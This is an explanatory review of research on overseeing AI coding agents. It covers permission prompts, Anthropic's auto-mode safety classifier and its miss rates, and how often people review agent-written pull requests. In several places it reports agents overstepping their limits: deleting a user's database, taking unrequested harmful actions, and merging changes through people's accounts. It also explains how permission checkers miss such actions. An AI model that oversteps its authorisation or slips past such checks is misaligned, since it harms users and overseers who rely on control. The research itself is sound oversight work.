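Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it was a coding study and that it was evaluating them, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. The command never ran. Anthropic compared these decisions with those of auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

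The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the other two numbers in this table follow from those:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a tester's decision to the classifier's would have raised the total from 937 to 943. But the testers weren't choosing entirely at random. If they had randomly refused 3% of requests, the rate for ordinary Claude Code users, they would have blocked about 32.

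The testers' block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The later group may include more people who click quickly. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

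Anthropic published the test to justify making auto mode the default, and didn't list the commands. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do little harm in a test environment. If so, developers at work would catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. To match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did.

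The test also includes no count of false alarms. But in Anthropic's March figures, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees, so it probably didn't score well by blocking nearly everything.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

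People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which involved no coding. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of those seven. Their job was easier than that of Anthropic's testers because the actions were described in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests were objectionable. They were much more likely to approve an action if it looked helpful. An unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight got approval from 88% of them, compared with 21% for a public post announcing that the user was traveling.

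Yan also tried reducing the number of prompts. One group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then saw 10.9 prompts on average. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on all 18 actions. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter about the remaining ones, at least in a single short session.

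### What the classifier misses

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. Many developers who keep the default settings now see few approval prompts, so the classifier makes most of the decisions about what to approve.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

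Vendors measured miss rates of 6–17% for such checkers, but independent researchers found much higher rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026) gave three agents 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, and counted how often each product's checker approved an action outside the limits in the benchmark's answer key.

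| Test | Actions the checker should have blocked | Share it approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic: real cases of Claude overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic: synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overstepping, Codex | – | 9.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code | 24 | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues: Codex | 84 | 93% |
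| Yang and colleagues: Qwen Code | 35 | 80% |

A plausible explanation for the gap is that 132 of the 143 actions that should have been off limits in the independent test broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should leave other people's alone. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, the checkers approved 8–26% of them and also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents received the rules at the start, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so stating the limits in the request worked better than any checker.

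A developer who knows who owns the files has an advantage over the classifier, but only if the prompt shows the owner and the developer reads it. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so it's unclear how often developers would have this advantage.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's classifier also detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as approval for overwriting a branch's history. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

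### Careful code reviewers also skip prompts

Some developers do say they check carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that close checking defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

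Most said they review selectively, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In Anthropic's test, however, the testers approved 86% of the planted commands, even though these were clearly dangerous. The two studies involved different people, so they don't prove that developers overestimate their own care, but they give a team little reason to rely on that care.

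Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how they review code and how they approve actions. They recruited for five weeks through social media posts, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 122 for reasons such as duplicate entries and failed attention checks, and 251 because the respondents finished a 20- to 30-minute survey in under 13 minutes. They removed another seven after reading suspicious answers by hand, including one that began "A strong survey response would be:". Such strict screening probably lost some honest respondents who work fast, but the main results had the same direction among Prolific respondents as among the rest.

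Overall, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, external services or connected tools (36%).

Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. But developers who inspected diffs checked some risky requests more closely, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to examine before approving.

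Wu and colleagues found that developers who let agents work more independently also tended to approve risky actions without close review more often. They compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval of the seven action types, and found this pattern in 48 of the 77 combinations. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't use more safeguards. Of the respondents who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some action type without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of one.

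These habits are self-reported and not necessarily bad. Approving a familiar test command without reading it is reasonable, and 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may shift their attention from the prompts to this kind of monitoring, which would make inattentive approval less worrying. But monitoring offers little protection against actions that take effect immediately. The engineer with the Terraform problem was following the agent's work when it deleted his database.

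The researchers also asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Two thirds wanted more reliable agents. Respondents also wanted to see what the agent does and why (35%), to set firm limits on what it can reach (34%), or to be able to undo its mistakes (19%). One would accept broad freedom if it were hard for the agent "to create a large, silent failure". Unlike reliability alone, limits and rollback reduce the damage when a developer fails to read an approval prompt.

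### Why do developers reject so many plans?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, thirteen times the rate for single permission requests. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. That may be right, but rejecting a plan, unlike denying a permission request, is a normal step in drafting. The plan prompt offers two ways to approve and a third option, "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. If users eventually approved every plan, a 39% rejection rate would mean an average of only about 1.6 versions per plan.

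Developers may also read plans more closely than permission requests. Anthropic's test planted no faulty plans, so the reasons are conjecture. One is probably that a plan gives developers more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks abstract plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things users are asked to approve, and raw one-line commands, which make up most prompts, as the least informative. A plan also arrives before the work starts, when the developer still has the goal in mind, while permission requests keep interrupting whatever the developer has moved on to.

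It's also possible that plans contain more to object to. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task, which a plan can reveal but a request to run the tests can't. People who ask for a plan are also probably more inclined to read it. An experiment like Anthropic's, with errors planted in plans as well as commands, could separate closer reading from these other explanations.

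A developer who approves a plan in Claude Code may not be asked to decide anything else for some time. The first option in the prompt approves the plan and switches to auto mode, which also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions. Edits to files inside the project skip auto mode's classifier, because Anthropic counts on people being able to review them later through version control. A developer who approves "wrap the payment call in a retry" might not see the resulting code until the pull request.

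## How many agent pull requests does a person review?

In studies of public GitHub repositories, people reviewed from 16% to almost 90% of agent pull requests. The figures vary mainly because the studies cover different projects and count different things as a review.

### The AIDev count

The lowest figure comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests in 116,211 repositories, described in *AIDev* (2026). Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests because it includes reviews and comments. The subset covers 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that 65% of the subset's pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex. The rest came from GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

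Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked whether people, AI systems or both had reviewed each of the 33,596 agent pull requests. They then compared agent and human pull requests in the repositories where the dataset has both. Before the comparison, they removed 1,044 pull requests from the human set because bots or agents had written them.

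| | Agent pull requests, all repositories | Agent pull requests, shared repositories | Human pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review by people and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Review by people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any review by a person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

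Across all repositories, people took part in reviewing 5,350 agent pull requests, or 15.9%. In the shared repositories, they took part in reviewing 2,896 of 9,616 agent pull requests (30.1%) and 1,718 of 5,574 human ones (30.8%).

### Why the same data give 16% and 30%

Across all repositories, people seem to ignore most of what agents submit, but in the shared repositories they seem to treat it much like their colleagues' work. The difference comes from the repositories outside the comparison, where people took part in reviewing only 2,454 of 23,980 agent pull requests (10%). The dataset has no human pull requests from these repositories, so it's unclear whether people review each other's changes there any more often. A project with one maintainer, for instance, may have no colleague to ask.

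The shared repositories offer a fairer comparison because the same maintainers handled both kinds of change under the same rules. The comparison is still imperfect because Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Another study of the same dataset also found that the response to an agent's pull request depends heavily on the project. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) modeled whether an agent pull request draws any review or comment, from a person or a bot. About 78% of the variation lay between repositories, even after accounting for the size of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity and age.

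Russo also found that 58% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 9.6% of the agent ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human ones. So even where people take part about equally often overall, agent pull requests are more likely to be merged almost immediately.

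The reported review rate for human pull requests in these projects is only 31%, partly because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without review comments as unreviewed. Their figures miss reviews in which a colleague reads the diff, finds nothing wrong and approves it without writing anything. Both 30% and 31% therefore probably underestimate review coverage.

### Comments that steer an agent

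People were the only reviewers of 5.7% of agent pull requests, compared with 16.5% of those written by humans. A larger share of their comments on agent pull requests were instructions to AI tools.

Duma and colleagues used text rules to sort human comments into three classes. A comment that pairs an agent's name with a command, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", counts as steering. Commands to test systems and similar tools count as automation, and everything else counts as direct review. The rules agreed with a manual check in 96.5% of 800 cases. Steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agent pull requests and 1.6% on human pull requests. Direct review made up 65.5% of human comments on agent pull requests and 93.6% on human ones. Direct review includes remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), because the researchers couldn't reliably separate them from real criticism.

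When people took part, they wrote an average of 1.4 direct review comments on an agent pull request and 2.4 on a human one. This difference probably overstates how much less they evaluated the agents' code. A reviewer who spots the missing payment key might write "@copilot fix the retry so it reuses the key", which would count as steering, though the same objection addressed to a colleague would count as direct review. With steering comments included, the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, so people still wrote slightly less about agents' changes.

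### Is the person who launched the agent a reviewer?

The AIDev subset ends in July 2025, and the share of agent pull requests that people review has probably risen since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 repositories that had both agent and human pull requests. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 this share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady 14% for human pull requests.

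This is where the figure of almost 90% comes from, and it rests on a generous definition. A pull request counts as reviewed if any human appears in its review thread, even if that human is its author. To see who took part, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the shares for each project and averaged them over the whole period, which gives small projects as much weight as large ones:

| People in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
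|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or whoever launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who launched the agent counts as the author, someone else examined 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the share of agent pull requests with independent review rises to about 66%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same data support opposite conclusions about whether agents have weakened independent review, depending on who counts as the author.

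The stricter count is probably the better guide for judgment calls that nobody flagged. The developer may well see the code with fresh eyes because she didn't write it, but she wrote the instruction that left the choice open. If she wasn't thinking about double charges when she asked for a payment retry, she may not think about them when she reads the diff. A colleague who has worked with the payment service is more likely to think of them.

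Teams also seem to choose which agent changes to merge without review. Among projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes went in without review, compared with 41% of their restructured code and 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewing tests less often makes sense if a faulty test does less harm than a faulty fix, but a passing test that nobody has read is weak evidence that the code works.

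### Review in AI research projects

The most recent figures come from projects that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations. It compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common. It counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. Unlike the count by Duma and colleagues, this includes approvals without comments.

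They treated accounts with at least 300 pull requests merged in any one quarter as a separate group. Comments are inline remarks by people, counted only on pull requests that a person reviewed.

| Merged pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
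| Traces of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.80 |

The review rate for AI changes was lower than for other changes in every month, typically by about 8 percentage points. That gap depends on a few busy projects. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted each repository by its number of active contributors instead of its number of pull requests, both rates for June 2026 were 78%.

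The paper calls the 42 high-volume accounts "fleet operators", meaning people who use automation to submit many changes. Some probably run many agents at once, since 300 merges in a quarter is nearly five every working day. But the researchers selected these accounts by volume alone and didn't check whether they used AI. The low rate therefore shows that review is rare when one account submits a lot of code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

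These high-volume accounts are few, but their share of merged pull requests grew from 4.7% in early 2024 to 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all three groups combined, review coverage fell from about 76% in January 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, it was 77% in both months.

Much of the unreviewed code came from newer projects that had little or no activity in 2024. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of the high-volume accounts' changes in June 2026, about the same as in January 2024, and overall review coverage rose slightly, from 76% to 78%. Established AI projects therefore seem to have kept up their reviewing.

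The number of comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, for changes with and without traces of AI. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but the drop also reflects larger pull requests. In their data, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to about 600 without traces of AI and 770 with them. Comments per pull request fell much less, from about 1.45 to 1.1 for both kinds.

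That could mean more problems go unmentioned, but the line count includes generated files that people don't normally read, and AI reviewers may now make some of the comments that people used to make. The similarity between the two groups is also hard to interpret. Traces of AI, such as a signature in a commit, appeared in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, but many agents leave none, so the other group certainly includes some AI-written code too.

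### Why maintainers merge or reject agents' changes

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset. When the data were collected, maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, closed 21.6% without merging, and left 6.9% open. The merge rate ranged from 43% for Copilot to 83% for Codex.

A rejection is often not evidence that the code was faulty. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests from popular repositories. In 35.7%, they found evidence that the change was faulty, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that it didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or being abandoned. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

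The same researchers read 364 merged pull requests and found that 79% had no revision after feedback and no commit from a reviewer. In 7.7%, the agent made changes that a reviewer had asked for, and in another 7.7% a reviewer edited the code. These corrections mostly concerned missing tests, CI settings and the project's conventions rather than what the program does. Peralta and colleagues had already excluded pull requests without any human comment, so projects where nobody was watching can't explain the 79%.

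Review plays a larger role in Nachuma and Zibran's study. In their statistical model, having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge, while adding tests made no clear difference. They also read 60 pull requests closely, half of them merged. In all 30 merged ones, the agent acted on specific feedback. Disagreement over design was the most common reason the other 30 failed, accounting for 10 of them. However, they chose some of the 60 deliberately and probably favored pull requests with a discussion to analyze. Maintainers are also more likely to spend time on changes that already look promising, which may partly explain the link between review and merging.

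A project's past experience with agents may matter more than the change itself. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Maintainers accepted about a third of the changes from agents with little success in their repository and 70% from agents with a good record there. Tests of any kind didn't raise the acceptance rate, and 61% of rejections had no stated reason.

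In one case, Devin reported cutting the running time of a scheduling function from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after the pull request opened, a maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new speed test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it after 1.1 hours. The review was thorough by the measures in this section, since it involved two people and a specific comment, but neither person reported repeating the measurement.

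Qi and colleagues ran such measurements for 30 merged fixes, and 18 had the promised effect. Fourteen changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. The sample is small and a change in behavior isn't always a fault, but reviewers could miss an unflagged judgment call in behavior that no test covers.

### Who starts the work and who merges it?

People are recorded as performing nearly all merges of agent pull requests. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) classified 29,585 closed agent pull requests from AIDev by who made the first commit and who merged the result. Bots performed 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges. A person had reviewed the change before 33 of those. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person may have set the repository to merge automatically once the tests passed.

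A person can merge a pull request without reading it. Chung and Hassan found that 76.5% of Codex pull requests were merged without entering review, while 90% of Copilot's and just over half of Devin's and Cursor's entered review. They count a pull request as entering review even if a review was only requested, so these figures reflect each tool's workflow more than how many people looked at the code.

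The classification of who started the work has a similar weakness. An agent made the first commit in at least 96% of pull requests from Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while a person did so in at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code. Chung and Hassan conclude that Copilot, Cursor and Devin act as collaborators that take the initiative, and Codex and Claude Code as assistants to people who direct the work. But they identified agents by account type and name, and Codex and Claude Code usually work through the developer's own account. Much of the contrast may therefore come from whose name each tool puts on its commits.

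### What public records miss

Every study of this kind has trouble telling agents from people, because agents can work through people's accounts. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that the pull requests of Codex and Claude Code, and most of Cursor's, come from developers' own accounts. If the agent leaves no other mark, researchers will count its work as human, which makes agent and human pull requests look more alike than they are. An agent can also approve or merge a change through a person's account, as *Who Approved This?* (2026) documents at a financial technology startup, and the record then shows a human reviewer.

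Other errors make coverage look too low. A developer may read every line in her editor and correct the agent several times before the pull request opens, and GitHub will have no record of it. This is probably common with agents like Claude Code. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, its users interrupted or corrected it on half of their prompts. Teammates may also discuss a change in a meeting or a chat. It is just as easy to overestimate coverage, because a hasty approval can leave the same entry as a careful one.

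The AIDev figures are also old for a fast-moving field. About 92% of the pull requests that Chung and Hassan studied date from April to September 2025, and the agents that wrote them have since had several successors. Qi and colleagues used a later release of the dataset, which contains 2.7 million agent pull requests, almost three times as many as the version behind the 16% figure. Agarwal and colleagues observed a fall in unreviewed merges, which suggests that the 16% figure would be higher today, at least if a review by the person who launched the agent counts.

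All of these studies cover public repositories, but much commercial software is private. Companies can require a colleague's approval for every change, which would bring recorded coverage close to 100%, but they may rely on agents far more heavily. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, several times the share of pull requests with traces of AI in the public projects. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's account isn't enough to establish a company's review rate, but it suggests that the public figures are a poor guide to what happens inside AI labs.

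## Do people review more carefully when they know an agent wrote the code?

Most reviewers say they review code more carefully when they know an agent wrote it. But in the two most recent experiments, telling reviewers that AI had written or helped write the code made no detectable difference to how they judged it.

### What reviewers say

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, found through open-source projects and LinkedIn. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI pull requests (those written mainly by an AI system). Everyone answered the same questions twice, first about human pull requests and then about AI ones.

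| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the outset | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low trust at the outset | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
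| Runs or inspects tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Steps through complicated logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Overall, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted AI ones more. Most (61.1%) said they need more evidence before they approve an AI pull request.

More respondents would run or inspect the tests in an AI pull request, but fewer would approve it because of them. Rahman and colleagues point out that a generated test can pass even if it leaves out the behavior that matters or repeats a wrong assumption in the code. The agent's payment retry test has this weakness because it covers only a request that fails before any money moves.

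The answers about reasoning are harder to reconcile. Nearly twice as many respondents said their own reasoning convinces them to approve AI code as said so about human code, yet fewer said they step through the logic of AI code mentally. Some may reason with the help of other methods, such as rewriting part of the logic themselves, which 11.1% said they do for human code and 20.5% for AI code. Others may have described the standard they think AI code deserves rather than what they do. Respondents chose about three checking methods for either kind of pull request, so even by their own account, they differ more in how they check AI code than in how much they check it.

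Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time they take. Running the code ranked higher for AI pull requests than for human-written ones, and weighing design trade-offs ranked lower. An activity can rank lower even if reviewers spend just as much time on it. Still, a reviewer who weighs trade-offs is more likely to ask, for example, whether charging a customer twice is worse than losing a sale.

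Blocking changes that reviewers still have doubts about won't help much with unflagged judgment calls either, because a reviewer who never wonders about the missing payment key will have no reason to block the change.

Much of the reported caution is about the people behind the code. For human pull requests, 77.9% of respondents go by the author's track record. For AI ones, 57.5% go by the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and only 32.3% by the tool's reputation. Missing tests and unclear intent were reasons to pause a review about equally often for both kinds of pull request, but uncertainty about who owns the code was twice as common a reason for AI ones (29.3%, compared with 14.6%).

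The survey may exaggerate these differences. The human and agent versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human one first, and respondents knew that the study compared the two. They could easily have felt they should answer the two differently. Even so, about half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of change.

### Who bears the cost of review?

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper on the same survey, reports how willing respondents were to accept changes without asking for more explanation if the changes had passed CI. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

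| Type of change | Human-written | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring meant to keep behavior the same | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Concurrency | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The gap is largest for restructured code. CI can confirm that restructuring preserves behavior only where tests cover it, so the reviewer has to rely on the author for the rest. For security-sensitive code, few respondents would accept even a human's change without an explanation. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

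Reviewing to a higher standard takes longer, and respondents also have more to review. Since AI pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% have seen an increase in the number awaiting review, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. To save time, many set conditions for starting a review. Two thirds want CI to pass first and 56.9% want a clear description, while 19.2% apply the same entry criteria to everyone. If an AI pull request has a vague, generic AI-written description, 64.9% of respondents are more likely to postpone or skip it. Some of the caution they report therefore leads them to review AI code less, or later.

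Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when a pull request looks complete but its purpose, testing or ownership is unclear. Respondents gave 128 written answers about effort. In 57% of these, they said they put more effort into a review when they can see that the contributor made an effort too, and in 45% they described switching to something like an audit when little human work was visible. One respondent called such a pull request "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in". An audit might be stricter than an ordinary review, or it might be a quick check that nothing looks dangerous. The survey didn't measure how long reviews took or how many mistakes reviewers caught.

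### What happens in real reviews?

Studies of real reviews disagree about whether AI code gets more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. But neither Duma and colleagues nor Bodkin and colleagues found that people gave AI changes extra attention. Agarwal and colleagues note that studies also disagree about acceptance rates, with some finding lower rates for agents and another finding higher rates for Claude and Codex.

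*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) compares AI and human changes using records of how the code was written. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports figures that appear to come from this study. AI-generated changes drew 1.39 times as many comments as human ones and 1.92 times as many blocking threads, which are objections that hold up a merge. Reviewers may have looked more closely at AI-generated changes, or they may have objected to the code itself regardless of who wrote it, since it used nearly twice as many loops and made 30–40% fewer calls to standard libraries.

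### Experiments that change only the label

Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing who wrote the code by showing people the same code under different author labels. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision, a small edit offered in response to a reviewer's comment. GitHub users can accept such an edit in a single action.

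Different participants saw different versions of the task. The code was either simple or complex, the label attributed the revision to a human or to AI, and the revision was either correct or wrong. The researchers sorted the decisions into three outcomes:

| | Participant accepts | Participant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | Appropriate compliance | Under-compliance |
| Wrong revision | Over-compliance | Appropriate compliance |

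Over-compliance means accepting a wrong revision, and under-compliance means rejecting a correct one. Measuring both makes it possible to distinguish care from suspicion. If the AI label only made reviewers suspicious, they would reject more revisions, both wrong and correct, whereas more careful reviewers should make fewer errors of both kinds.

The label had no statistically supported effect on the outcomes, but code complexity did. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that complex code leaves reviewers overloaded and uncertain, and so more likely to accept a suggestion already in front of them. They found no statistical support for the idea that the effect of complexity depends on the label.

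However, the experiment can't rule out a moderate label effect. Suppose half of the 385 participants saw a wrong revision, split evenly between the two labels, and about half of them accepted it. Each group would have about 96 people, and the 95% margin of error on the difference between their acceptance rates would be about 14 percentage points. If the AI label reduced the acceptance of wrong revisions from 50% to 40%, which would be a useful improvement for a team, a study of this size would probably miss it.

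A larger experiment also found no effect of an AI label, though on different outcomes. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. The description of each change ended with a statement either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used. The page also listed the supposed author's rank as either Level 1 or Principal.

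Engineers rated the competence of authors who had supposedly used AI 0.034 points lower on a standardized scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.130 lower to 0.061 higher. The AI label didn't change their ratings of the code or the number of comments they wrote. But they rated the same code as lower quality, less readable and less secure when a Level 1 engineer had supposedly written it. So the experiment could detect the effect of a label, although the rank appeared next to the author's name and photo, where people were more likely to see it than the AI label, which was a sentence in the description.

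Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed the AI label. At least some had, since 28 of 238 optional written responses to AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 responses to the other code. A more serious limitation for judging care is that the study measured ratings and comment counts, not how many bugs people found, although three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers made at least one comment compulsory.

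### Earlier label studies

Older studies did find label effects, mostly on how reviewers judged the author. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers rated the same Python code, and those who believed its author had used AI rated that person 9% less competent. Butler and colleagues cite a paper by members of the same team in which the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves and almost disappeared among those who had. In the Microsoft study, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code, which could explain why it found no penalty.

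In a 2020 experiment, Huang, Leach and colleagues used eye tracking and brain imaging while 37 students reviewed pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted work attributed to the machine slightly less often. But the "machine" was an automated repair tool that predated coding agents, so the finding may not apply well to reviewers who work with agents every day.

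The best experimental evidence for greater care comes from Tang and colleagues, who in 2024 had 28 students check and repair short pieces of AI-written code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that students who knew AI had written the code searched and verified more, but also had a higher mental workload. According to Rahman and colleagues, some measures of performance improved as well. The study was small, though, and its task differed from review because a person repairing code has to look for the fault, while a reviewer can approve a change without looking for one.

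### Why do the survey and the experiments disagree?

Reviewers may not do what they say they do, because people are often poor judges of their own attention. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the profile picture on a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so. A developer may believe that she examines AI code more closely and still read it much like any other code, especially when many pull requests are waiting.

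Reviewers may also check AI pull requests more closely because of what is in them, rather than because of the label. Of the 225 survey respondents who explained their views, 158 found AI pull requests harder to approve. The most common reason (40.5%) was that AI misses project context and business constraints. Respondents also described oversized changes, weak tests and submitters who couldn't explain the code. A label on a short piece of code changes none of these things. If this explanation is right, reviewers would be just as careful with a human pull request that had the same faults.

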